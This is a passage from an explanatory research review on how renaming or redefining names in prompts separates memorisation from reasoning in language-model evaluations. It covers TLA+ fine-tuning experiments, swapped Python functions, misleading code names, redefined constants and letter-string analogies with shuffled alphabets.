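To separate memory from the difficulty of new names, an experimenter has to control what the model has seen. Bisharat and colleagues did this with two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma 4 31B. They randomly divided the tasks into halves A and B and fine-tuned two copies of each model (that is, continued their training on a small set of examples). One copy trained on half A and the other on half B, and both also trained on 292 other TLA⁺ tasks. Each training example paired a description with its original specification, and each copy went through its examples three times.

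Each test task had therefore been seen by only one of the two copies. Comparing the copies on the same task removes the effect of differences in task difficulty, which the comparison of old and new Java bugs could not do.

For each task, let c be a copy's pass rate with the original names and r its pass rate with the new ones, so that c − r is the drop. The difference in differences, or DiD, is the drop for the copy that saw the task minus the drop for the copy that didn't, averaged over all n tasks:

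DiD = (1/n) Σ [(c − r) when seen − (c − r) when unseen].

The average drop on unseen tasks is the renaming cost, the loss of accuracy that new names cause on tasks the model has never seen. Here is the calculation for two tasks with invented pass rates:

| Task | Seen: original, new | Drop | Unseen: original, new | Drop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 80%, 40% | 40 | 40%, 20% | 20 | 20 |
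| Clock | 100%, 80% | 20 | 60%, 40% | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 90%, 60% | 30 | 50%, 30% | 20 | 10 |

The copies that had seen the tasks drop 30 points after renaming. Renaming itself accounts for 20 of those points, since a copy with no memory of the tasks loses them too, and the remaining 10 are the DiD. An evaluator who tested only the copies that had seen the tasks might attribute all 30 points to memory.

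The DiD measures only the part of memory's benefit that renaming removes. In the example, training on a task raises the pass rate by 40 points with the original names (from 50% to 90%) and by 30 points with the new names (from 30% to 60%). The DiD is therefore 10 points, and most of the benefit remains after renaming. A model can remember a great deal and still show a small drop if it remembers the structure of a solution and can put new names into it.

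In the real experiment, the behavioural grade gave these results, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

| Measure | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from training on a task, original names | 7.6 (3.8 to 12.0) | 8.0 (3.6 to 12.9) |
| Renaming cost on unseen tasks | 4.9 (2.0 to 8.4) | 1.3 (−2.0 to 4.9) |
| DiD | 3.3 (−0.2 to 7.3) | 3.6 (−0.9 to 8.2) |
| Total drop on seen tasks | 8.2 | 4.9 |

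Qwen lost 4.9 points on tasks that were not in its fine-tuning data. On this estimate, renaming itself accounts for about 60% of its total drop on seen tasks, compared with about a quarter for Gemma. The intervals are far too wide to rely on either share, but they show that no fixed correction would work for every model. An evaluator can't subtract Qwen's 4.9 points from another model's drop and attribute the rest to memory.

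It is less certain whether renaming removed any of the benefit of training, because both intervals for the DiD include zero. Under the name-based grade, the DiD is clearly positive for both models (3.5 for Qwen and 5.8 for Gemma), but that grade has the same problem with missing names as before. A copy trained on a task could have learned the names the task's configuration file requires, and it would lose that advantage when the names change.

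Random names could also have lowered scores by taking up more space. A string such as Bvwcdylhaazalut splits into many short tokens, and the average reference grew from 1,457 tokens to 1,630. Qwen could generate at most 1,024 tokens, so some of its answers ended before the specification was complete. The share of its outputs that were cut off or incomplete was 13% to 17% with the original names and 17% to 19% with the new ones.

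To check whether truncation caused the renaming drop, Bisharat and colleagues looked only at the 43 tasks on which every output was complete. The drop rose to 9.8 points on these tasks, with an interval from 3.7 to 16.3, whereas it should have disappeared if truncation had caused it. These are the shorter tasks, which Qwen probably solved more often before renaming, so it had more accuracy to lose.

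### Memory of the text

Pass rates are a coarse measure of memory when most answers fail. Bisharat and colleagues therefore also measured the average log probability per token that each copy assigned to the reference specification, given its description.

Training on a task raised this average by 0.34 for Qwen. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical token of the reference became about 40% more probable. With the new names, the gain was 0.18, or about 20%. Renaming therefore removed roughly half of the gain, and the results for Gemma were nearly the same. Qwen's gain was smaller after renaming on all 110 tasks that had a configuration file.

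Half of the gain remained, although the renamed specifications had never appeared in training. They still share most of their text with the originals, since renaming doesn't change the keywords, the operators or the order of the definitions. But renaming reduced the gain even on these unchanged parts, from 0.31 to about 0.24. The familiar names seem to have also helped the model recall the text around them.

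There are precedents for a clear effect on probability alongside an uncertain effect on correctness. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes earlier work by Magar and Schwartz that distinguishes storing a test item from using it to answer, since a model can store an item without using it. Similarly, a model may assign a higher probability to a reference specification and still produce something that TLC rejects, because one wrong condition is enough to fail.

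### From fine-tuning to pretraining

The experimenter controls what a model sees in fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can't show what the model saw earlier, when it was pretrained on a huge general collection of text. "Unseen" here means only that a task was missing from one copy's fine-tuning data, so Qwen and Gemma may still have seen some of these public specifications in pretraining. If they did, part of the 4.9-point drop that looks like an effect of renaming itself could be due to memory.

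Tasks published after a model's release would give a cleaner estimate. Barrier may be one such task, since *Adding Barrier synchronization and Auxiliary Variable examples* (2025) shows that Differdange's module joined the main public collection of TLA⁺ examples in August 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5-Coder. But public TLA⁺ code is scarce, so there may not be enough such specifications for a test. Fine-tuning on 292 other tasks with ordinary names also adapted both copies to such names, which could have increased the drop from unusual ones.

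The memory that fine-tuning creates may also differ from the memory that pretraining leaves. Each copy saw its tasks three times shortly before the test, paired with the same descriptions the test used. A model that learns from a public repository normally sees only the specification file, mixed in with other training data. To imitate this, Bisharat and colleagues trained two more Qwen copies on the raw files. These copies still assigned higher probability to the specifications they had seen, but the gain in correctness was only 2.7 points, with an interval that includes zero.

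This second pair also raises doubts about the renaming drop. On unseen tasks, it lost only 0.4 points after renaming, compared with 4.9 for the first pair, even though both used the same base model and tasks. The intervals overlap, so chance could explain the difference. But the intervals reflect only the choice of tasks, not the variation between training runs, and each copy came from a single run, so the 4.9-point drop is more uncertain than its interval suggests.

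The fine-tuning method, LoRA, trains only a small set of weights added to the original model. Bisharat and colleagues point out that it may therefore leave weaker memories than pretraining does. Timing could have the opposite effect, because a fine-tuned model is tested before it has had much chance to forget. *Train Once, Answer All*, a 2025 study of many experiments within one pretraining run, inserted the answers to benchmark questions into the training data between 4 and 144 times. The model's advantage on those questions faded as training on other text continued, though it remained detectable for the questions that had appeared 144 times.

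A more direct approach is to insert test items during pretraining and then rename them. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews several experiments that planted test data during pretraining. Renaming the planted items would show how much of a drop comes from memorization during pretraining, at least for models small enough to train from scratch. For Opus 4.8, whose training data is unknown, the 3.1 points can't be divided between memory and the added difficulty of the new names.

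### Renaming and scrambling

Comparing old and new names also assumes that renaming leaves the task unchanged. In ALIAS, the parser and TLC confirmed this for each specification, and 35 of the original 146 were left out of the test set. A September 2026 study of decompiled code shows what can go wrong without such checks.

A decompiler turns a finished program back into readable code, but it can't recover the original names, so it invents labels such as param_1. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, asked language models to suggest better ones. A model might work out a good name by following where each value goes, which programmers call the data flow, or it might recognise a familiar kind of function. To tell these apart, Asjad changed the names in the input in two ways. This simplified loop, which counts the characters in a text, illustrates the difference:

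| Version | Code |
|---|---|
| Original | `for (i = 0; s[i] != 0; i = i + 1) n = n + 1;` |
| Consistent renaming | `for (s = 0; n[s] != 0; s = s + 1) i = i + 1;` |
| Scrambling | `for (n = 0; i[n] != 0; s = i + 1) s = n + 1;` |

Consistent renaming, the kind used so far, makes the code look odd, but the code still counts characters. Scrambling picks a new name separately for each occurrence of an old one. The loop then tests one variable and changes another, so a reader can no longer tell where each value is used.

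Asjad measured the damage by taking pairs of places in the code that referred to the same value and counting how many still shared a name. Consistent renaming preserved all of them. Scrambling preserved 28%, about what chance would give. An early draft of the study had used consistent renaming and wrongly described it as a test of data flow, even though every pair still shared a name. Asjad found the mistake only after adding this check.

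Neither change measurably reduced how well the suggested names matched the original programmer's. The models' names scored 0.07 to 0.14 above chance on a similarity scale, and scrambling shifted that margin by at most 0.02 compared with consistent renaming. This held for both models, even on 20 functions written for the study, which neither model could have memorised. The test could have missed effects smaller than about 0.06. The models may have inferred names from the operations that scrambling leaves unchanged. For example, a variable that goes up by one in a loop is probably a counter.

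A drop under scrambling would mean something different from a drop under renaming. If each mention of b0 and b1 in the Barrier task were randomly replaced with one or the other, no reader could work out which processes have to wait. A model that reasoned perfectly from the description would fail, while one that remembered the published module might still succeed. Scrambling is therefore closer to deleting the definitions than to renaming, and a large drop would suggest that the model had been using the information in the prompt.

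## Familiar names with the wrong meaning

A familiar name with the wrong meaning gives a model a competing answer, which a nonce word or random string does not. Suppose a prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. A model that uses the new definition answers 4, while one that uses the usual value answers 3.

Evaluators can therefore check whether wrong answers follow the old meaning, as with the RCC-8 swap. Names such as "attack" in Mystery Blocksworld have no associated published answer, but they can still interfere because a word's ordinary meaning makes the supplied one harder to use.

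### Unrelated words in games

Games allow a direct comparison between names that are ordinary words and names that mean nothing. In February 2026, Maciej Świechowski, Adam Żychowski and Jacek Mańdziuk published *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, which tested four models on 35 games, including chess, checkers and Pac-Man. Each prompt gave the rules of a game, written in a formal language, and a sequence of five moves. The model had to give the exact state of the game after those moves as a list of facts, such as the contents of each board cell. A simulator supplied the correct answer.

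The researchers gave each game its original names and three sets of new ones:

| Original | Placeholder | Random string | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| cell | term12 | AoinIj6 | openvessel |
| opponent | term14 | Uivv5E | calmcompass |

These are the shares of final states that each model got exactly right, with the average Jaccard score in brackets:

| Model | Original names | Random strings | Placeholders | Dictionary words |
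|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% (0.87) | 64.3% (0.90) | 58.3% (0.82) | 52.3% (0.85) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% (0.84) | 41.1% (0.82) | 42.7% (0.78) | 31.3% (0.77) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.9% (0.69) | 7.9% (0.35) | 8.3% (0.30) | 1.4% (0.24) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% (0.49) | 5.9% (0.34) | 1.0% (0.29) | 0.1% (0.26) |

Dictionary words lowered every model's exact-match score the most. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that these words confuse the models because their real-world meanings conflict with the rules. They think random strings did less harm because the strings have no meaning and are easier to tell apart than names like term12 and term14.

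The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers chose neutral words, mostly from nature, geography and household objects, and nothing about an open vessel suggests a different rule for a cell on a board. The names are also long compounds that the model had to copy correctly in every fact it wrote, so some of the loss could come from copying mistakes. Placeholders, which have no everyday meaning, cut gpt-oss-120b's score from 38.9% to 8.3%, so new names can lower a score sharply even when they aren't misleading.

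The ranking also depends on the measure. By Jaccard score, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with dictionary words than with placeholders, and better with random strings than with the original names. Formatting errors explain some of this unevenness. In a game called battlebrushes, the model repeatedly misplaced brackets and scored zero for states whose facts were right. With placeholders, its share of exact states rose from 65% to 90% in checkers but fell from 80% to 15% in a game called platformJumpers.

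Small mistakes also add up over a sequence of moves. With placeholders instead of the original names, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of exact states was 9 points lower after one move and 18 points lower after ten. A drop from renaming on a long task can therefore come from a much smaller difficulty at each step.

### Two swapped Python functions

An exchange of two familiar names creates a much sharper conflict than "openvessel" does. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tested this in Python, a programming language that lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions. Normally, `len` returns the length of a list and `print` displays something on the screen. This short program, adapted from theirs, exchanges the two names in its first line:

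```
len, print = print, len
def show_size(items):
    "Show how many items there are"
    len(print(items))
```

The last line looks wrong but is correct, because after the exchange `print(items)` returns the number of items and `len` displays it. The usual `print(len(items))` now displays the whole list, then stops with an error when it tries to take the length of `None`.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues took 1,000 functions from public code repositories and put a similar swap before each one, which made the original function body wrong. They then compared the probability that a model assigned to the original body with the probability it assigned to a corrected one. Every model they tested this way assigned a higher probability to the wrong body every time. Within the GPT-3 and OPT families, the gap was wider for larger models.

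They couldn't obtain such probabilities from chat models, so they showed these models both programs and asked which was "more likely to be correct". Two versions of Claude chose the right program 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4%. Models that were merely confused would have scored near 50%, as if guessing, so these low scores are a clear sign that the old meaning caused the errors.

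The chat results are harder to interpret because "more likely" in the question could be read as "more normal-looking". The probabilities have a similar weakness, since they measure how predictable a text is to a model, and a model trained on public repositories may have memorised some of the original functions. When the researchers exchanged functions that are not built into Python, four GPT-3 models still preferred the usual code, but less strongly, as expected if the preference depends on how familiar the names are.

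A conversation with GPT-4 shows that a model can understand a redefinition and still not apply it. GPT-4 first completed the function in the usual way, which was wrong here, even though it correctly explained that the program's first line swapped the two names. It wrote the right line only after three follow-up questions. A comprehension check of the kind Wu and colleagues recommend would not have predicted this failure, because GPT-4 could explain the swap.

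### Names borrowed from another program

The Python experiment has no condition with meaningless names, so it can't separate the harm of losing the usual names from the harm of adding misleading ones. Shen and colleagues made that comparison in their 2026 study of code comprehension, using a framework called Face/Off. They replaced the names in each program with placeholders such as func0 and var1 in one version, and with names from an unrelated program, the donor, in another. The code did the same thing in every version.

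In one test, the model saw a program and two descriptions, one of the program itself and one of the donor, and had to choose the right one. In another, it had to complete a partly written function, which then had to pass a set of tests. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Description: original names | Description: placeholders | Description: borrowed names | Completion: original names | Completion: placeholders | Completion: borrowed names |
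|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 | 66.9 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 | 62.2 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

For three of the four models, placeholders barely changed accuracy at choosing a program's description, but borrowed names lowered it by 20 to 25 points. Both kinds of name prevent a model from recalling a program by its original names, so the drop came from the misleading meanings of the borrowed names rather than from lost recall.

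In the description test, every wrong answer is the donor's description, so little can be inferred from a single error about its cause. The comparison with placeholders connects the errors to the names. Shen and colleagues found further evidence in summaries written by the models. Summaries of programs with borrowed names resembled the donor's description more than they resembled a random one, but they were still closer to the right description.

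In one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to complete a function that calculates how far numbers lie from their average. The code it was given already computed the average. With placeholder names, the model completed the function correctly. When the function was called `even_odd_count` and the average `even_count`, the model instead wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers in the list and returned the difference between the two counts.

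This looks more like interference than recall of a particular program. The donor problem is in the same public benchmark, and its solution returns the number of even and odd digits in a single integer. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote new code that fitted the words in the names rather than reproducing that solution.

The model also may not have been wrong to trust those names. The prompt omitted the problem description and any warning that the names were unreliable. A programmer who found an average stored in a variable called `even_count` might well conclude that the line was a mistake. Names in real code are evidence of what whoever wrote it intended, so a model that gives them some weight will usually do better.

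Shen and colleagues therefore tried telling the models that the names might have been changed. They also showed the models examples of misleading code with correct answers, and asked them to replace the names with placeholders before summarising a program. These measures recovered only part of the loss, so the lack of a warning does not fully explain why the models relied on the names.

Misleading names had little effect on accuracy when nearby code made the answer clear. In a separate test, three models had to identify a variable's type, such as a list or a number, in 317 cases where the surrounding lines settled it. For example, a variable that starts as an empty list is a list, even if its name is `total_price`. Replacing the variable's name with a placeholder or a misleading word changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points. Interference seems to matter most when a model has to work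 out what a whole program does. Consistent with this, replacing a function's name, which usually describes its whole purpose, lowered summary scores more than replacing a parameter or variable name.

### People and models on the same code

The planning studies left open how much misleading names would hamper people. A 2026 study of code offers a comparison. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave seven small models the same tasks that an earlier study had given to 50 computer science students. Each task showed a short function and an input and asked for the exact output. There were 20 functions, with their original names, with short meaningless names, or with misleading ones. (Other versions changed the structure of the code.)

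| Who answered | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6% | 23.4% | 12.4% |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Beginners | 34.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| Intermediate | 45.1% | 43.1% | 37.5% |
| Most experienced | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |

The other four models scored below 15% with every kind of name. The two best, which write out their reasoning, did about as well with meaningless names as with the originals, but lost 10 to 12 points with misleading ones. This matches the pattern in Face/Off and extends it to reasoning models, though only small ones.

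The students as a group lost less than one point when misleading names replaced meaningless ones, and the most experienced students did better. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen conclude that experienced programmers rely less on names and more on the code's structure, and that no model shows this pattern.

There are too few human answers to support much of a contrast with the models. The percentages correspond to 41 correct answers out of 106 with meaningless names and 46 out of 121 with misleading ones. People's accuracy could have dropped as much as the models' did without the study detecting it. The most experienced students appeared to improve, from 17 correct answers out of 42 with the original names to 15 out of 27, but this could easily be chance.

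The models' losses were also concentrated in JavaScript. Compared with meaningless names, misleading names lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy by about 20 points in JavaScript and 5 in Python. SmolLM3-3B's accuracy fell by about 19 points in JavaScript and 1 in Python. Each language had only ten functions, so a few particularly confusing names may account for most of the result.

On a larger set of 50 problems, Le and colleagues checked whether misleading names made models more confident in wrong answers, as might happen if a familiar word suggested a false but convincing reading. Confidence in wrong answers was higher with misleading names than with meaningless ones on 24 problems and lower on 26. The models' correct answers also took about the same amount of reasoning with either kind of name, so interference can evidently lower accuracy without changing the length of the reasoning.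 In Blocksworld, by contrast, misleading words made Qwen3-32B reason much longer.

### Flipped labels

The Python programs explicitly redefined names, but a prompt can also introduce a new meaning through examples. In few-shot classification, the prompt contains several labelled examples, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", and the model must label a new one.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) replaced the labels in the examples with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell. The models were evidently using the meanings of "positive" and "negative" they had learned in training, rather than learning from the examples which label went with which kind of text.

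Reversed labels, unlike random ones, follow a rule. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) marked all the positive examples "negative" and vice versa. Small models kept to the usual meanings, but the largest followed the reversed labels so often that their accuracy, measured against the usual meanings, fell below chance. Oddly, models with additional training in following instructions were less likely to adopt the reversed labels.

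### Redefined constants and operators

Stated redefinitions produced the opposite trend in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks. One of them, Redefine, contains 1,244 questions that redefine symbols, such as by setting π to 462. People agreed with the intended answers on every question in a sample of at least 50. Larger models tended to do worse, and McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to a "strong prior", meaning that the larger model has learned the usual meaning better and gives less weight to the prompt.

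The two findings may be compatible. A series of examples with reversed labels shows the model repeatedly what to do, while a single sentence about π has to outweigh everything the model has read about π. Both sets of experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and the trend on several of the prize-winning tasks reversed when researchers tested larger models.

Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, extended the idea to 15 constants and a range of units. Some redefinitions assign a new value, and others exchange one known constant for another. For the question "What is π multiplied by 3?", the possible answers are easy to tell apart:

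| Meaning of π in the prompt | Correct answer | Answer from the usual value |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 13.5 | 9.42 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 9.42 |
| −10 | −30 | 9.42 |
| the golden ratio, φ | 4.85 | 9.42 |

Larger models were more likely to fall back on the usual values. They were also more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline. Different ways of prompting changed how often models fell back on the usual values, but none stopped them from doing so.

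Some of the harder questions are poor tests of this, because the usual answer is defensible. One redefines π and asks for the surface area of the Earth. With π set to 4.5, the formula 4πr² gives about 731 million square kilometres instead of 510 million. A model that answers 510 million may have ignored the redefinition, or it may have correctly reasoned that redefining π doesn't change the size of the Earth. Other redefinitions, such as a minute that lasts −50 seconds, are impossible if taken literally, and a model might reasonably refuse to work with them. These questions were not part of the Inverse Scaling Prize, so the perfect human agreement found there doesn't apply to them.

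Redefining a familiar word can work well in simple sentences. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) told a model that "letter" means "mouse" and asked it to continue "The cat chased the tiny gray". The probability of "letter" rose from 0% to 59%, and that of "mouse" fell from 18% to 2%. The remaining 39% or so went to other continuations.

More recent models still make occasional mistakes with redefined logic. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on 30 short problems. The scores imply that seven of the problems redefined an operator or a logic gate. Claude and ChatGPT each got six of these right, and Gemini got five. There are too few problems to show reliably how common such errors are, but individual answers show how the errors differ.

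In one problem, AB, which normally means "A and B", is redefined as A + B, which means "A or B". The task is to simplify AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A". Under the usual meaning, the answer is B, because either A or A′ is always true. Under the new meaning, the expression means "A or B, or not A or B", which is always true, so the answer is 1. Claude followed the redefinition, while ChatGPT and Gemini both gave the usual answer, B.

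Another problem describes a NAND gate that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. A real NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. ChatGPT accepted the description. Claude rejected it and used the standard definition, which Thota and colleagues counted as an error because the task was to follow the prompt. But an engineer who found that description in a manual would probably also suspect a mistake.

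### Recall, interference or doubt

In both logic problems, the wrong answer came from the usual definition, but probably for different reasons. ChatGPT and Gemini seem to have applied the usual rule without regard to the new one, while Claude openly objected to the new definition. A count of answers that match the old meaning would treat all three alike. More generally, several explanations predict the same wrong answers:

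| Explanation | Wrong answers to expect | A check that could help |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalls the usual meaning | The usual answer | Use an empty name and see whether the usual answer disappears |
| The word's meaning interferes | Answers that fit the word's everyday sense, or simply more mistakes | Compare empty names with several sets of misleading ones |
| The model doubts the prompt | The usual answer, perhaps with an objection | State that the new definition is intentional |
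| The model misses the new definition | The usual answer | Ask what the name means in this task |

Error analysis is best at showing that a name's old meaning contributed to the wrong answers, but evaluators need to know how often the same wrong answer would appear without the misleading name. In the Face/Off description test, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the donor's description 7% of the time with the original names, 19% with placeholders and 48% with borrowed names. Only the increase from 19% to 48% can count as an effect of the borrowed names. Without the placeholder version, an evaluator would have attributed the whole increase from 7% to them.

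Error analysis is less good at separating recall from interference, because there is no sharp line between them. Taking `len` to mean "length" draws on knowledge of Python, and taking `even_count` to mean a count of even numbers draws on knowledge of English, but both kinds of knowledge come from training. Recall and interference are easiest to tell apart when a stored answer exists and differs from what the word alone would suggest, as with the donor program that GPT-3.5 Turbo did not reproduce. In the games, there was no stored answer about an "openvessel", so the extra errors can't be recall of the word's published meaning. Świechowski and colleagues have released the models' outputs, and comparing the wrong facts could show whether the models mixed up the words' meanings or only misspelled them.

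A model can also correct a prompt without saying so, which is harder to identify than stated doubt. The rules of one game, called farmers, left out two provisions that a reader would expect from common sense: a player who buys or grows one kind of goods should lose any other kind already held. The two Gemini models applied these missing rules and so produced states that the simulator counted as wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not mention the omission in its answers, but pointed it out when the researchers asked directly whether the rules contained mistakes.

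A model may also treat an incomplete definition as complete. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to spot definitions that the researchers had falsified. All the models missed 69 of them. One of these omits the words "between the user and the system" from a description of a system whose interaction resembles a human dialogue. The study suggests that models with broad background knowledge supply the missing words. In some cases, a model's written reasoning identified a problem but its verdict still followed the familiar definition, so written reasoning doesn't reliably show what determined the answer.

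## Letter analogies with a shuffled alphabet

A shuffled alphabet moves nearly every letter out of an order that people and language models have memorized, whereas redefining π or `len` changes only one or two meanings. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers mostly agreed that the models of the time scored badly on puzzles with such alphabets, but they disagreed about why. The models might have depended on familiar puzzles from training, or the new alphabets might have required a skill that has little to do with analogy.

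### One puzzle in three alphabets

If abc becomes abd, what should ijk become? Most people answer ijl, because the last letter of abc moved one step along the alphabet. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, proposed these letter-string analogies in the 1980s as a simple setting for studying how people reason by analogy. Here is a slightly longer puzzle of the same kind, followed by versions with a shuffled alphabet and with symbols:

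| Order to use | Example | Question | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ordinary alphabet | `a b c d` → `a b c e` | `i j k l` → ? | `i j k m` |
| `xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse` | `x y l k` → `x y l w` | `t n j r` → ? | `t n j q` |
| `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {` and so on | `* @` → `* %` | `~ $` → ? | `~ {` |

In the shuffled version, the prompt prints the new order, in which w comes right after k, so the last letter of the example again moved one step. The letter after r is q, which gives `t n j q`. A solver who saw the rule but used the ordinary alphabet would write `t n j s`. Only two neighbouring pairs keep their usual order (x before y, and o before p), so the ordinary alphabet almost never gives the right next letter.

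Another solver might write `t n j w`, using the rule "replace the last letter with w". That rule also fits the example, so the puzzle has no single right answer. But the researchers in this dispute count the more abstract answer as correct, and most people prefer it.

### GPT-3 and the students

The dispute began when Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, letter-string analogies in the ordinary alphabet. The problems used six changes: extending a sequence, moving the last letter forward in the alphabet, moving the first letter back, removing a repeated letter, replacing an out-of-place letter, and sorting. In harder problems, the question also looked different from the example, for instance because every letter was doubled.

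GPT-3 did better than the students overall, with 1.76 times their odds of a correct answer, mostly because of the simplest problems. Guessing would score close to zero, since the solver has to write out the whole string. The problems that were hard for the students also tended to be hard for GPT-3. Webb and colleagues concluded that large language models had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without training on them.

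Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that the models might well have had such training. Webb's team had acknowledged during peer review that a number of web pages discuss letter-string puzzles. If GPT-3 had learned from those pages, its score would be weak evidence that it can solve new problems.

### Altered alphabets

To make the puzzles less familiar, Hodel and West used the shuffled alphabet in the table and lengthened the change from one step to two, so that `x y l k` became `x y l b`. They tested GPT-3 and 121 students at the University of Washington. The students did about as well as on the original problems, but GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of change.

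GPT-3 kept roughly its original accuracy on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting. The answers to both use only letters already in the question, and a solver can turn `t t j q h g` into `t j q h g` without using any alphabet. The new order therefore lowered accuracy mostly on problems where GPT-3 had to find a letter in that order. Hodel and West took the failures as evidence that GPT-3 could solve only simple problems of a kind it had probably seen in training.

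Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, varied the alphabet more gradually. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and compared 136 people with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Later that year they extended the study to harder problems and 263 people, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). These are the average scores in the larger study, over all the alphabets tested, including the ordinary one:

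| Solver | Simplest problems | One added difference | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 36% | 32% | 26% |
| GPT-3 | 49% | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 18% | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 45% | 27% | 22% | 20% |

On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed fairly level across the alphabets. The models' accuracy fell when letters moved and fell again with symbols. But the claim that people cope with altered alphabets holds only for these simple problems. When the question differed from the example in one further way, people also did much worse with symbols. With three differences, everyone did poorly whatever the alphabet. (GPT-3's 33% leaves out symbols, because OpenAI had withdrawn the model, so it isn't directly comparable with the 36% for people.)

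The comparison also depended on which people were tested. On the simplest problems in the ordinary alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell's online participants did better than Webb's students, while GPT-3 scored about the same in both studies. GPT-3 might not have looked better than people in 2022 if Webb and colleagues had recruited a different group.

People and the models also made different kinds of mistakes. In samples of wrong answers, Lewis and Mitchell found that 39% of people's errors followed another rule that fitted the example, as `t n j w` does, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. Many of the "wrong" human answers were therefore reasonable, while the models more often applied a rule that didn't fit or gave an answer with no apparent rule.

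### The counting objection

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) accepted that the models failed on shuffled alphabets but offered another explanation. They argued that solving such a problem requires converting letters into positions in the printed list, which takes precise counting. Language models were known to count badly, so a model could work out the analogy correctly and still give the wrong answer.

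They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. They did not tell it to use code or that positions mattered. In one problem, `q a h v` became `q a h m`, and GPT-4 had to change `k w b f` in the same way. It wrote a program to look up the positions, found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to position 17 (counting from zero), and moved `f` two places to get the correct answer, `k w b t`.

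Without code, GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems. With code, its score was statistically indistinguishable from that of the people in the study, 99 of whom solved one-step problems and 97 two-step problems. The error counts in the 2024 preprint imply these results for GPT-4 with code:

| Kind of change | One step, correct out of 10 | Two steps, correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
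| Move the last letter forward | 10 | 9 |
| Move the first letter back | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Replace a letter out of place | 0 | 0 |
| Sort | 3 | 3 |
| All | 40 of 60 | 30 of 60 |

The low score for extending a sequence by two steps supports the counting explanation. In the nine failures, GPT-4 did not use code to measure the step size and wrongly took it to be one. The scores of zero are harder to attribute to counting, although 16 of the 20 errors behind them followed another rule that fitted the example. With only 120 problems, the comparison with people could also have missed a difference of several points.

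The published version of the reply, by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), adds two controls. When the researchers told the same code-running model not to use code, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code, not from another feature of that version. GPT-4 did a little better when asked to reason step by step in words, but it still scored well below people. It also gave the correct distance between two letters of the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time, even though the letters were never more than two places apart in either direction.

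This version of GPT-4 probably did not succeed with code by remembering the published puzzles. Hodel and West's alphabet was online before its training data ended, but Webb and colleagues got nearly the same scores with a new alphabet of their own.

Lewis and Mitchell rejected the premise that the puzzles require counting. A solver only needs to know that q comes after r, not that r is the twelfth letter of the shuffled alphabet. They wanted to test this understanding of "next" and "previous" in an unfamiliar order. They also pointed out that Hofstadter had meant to keep arithmetic out of letter-string puzzles.

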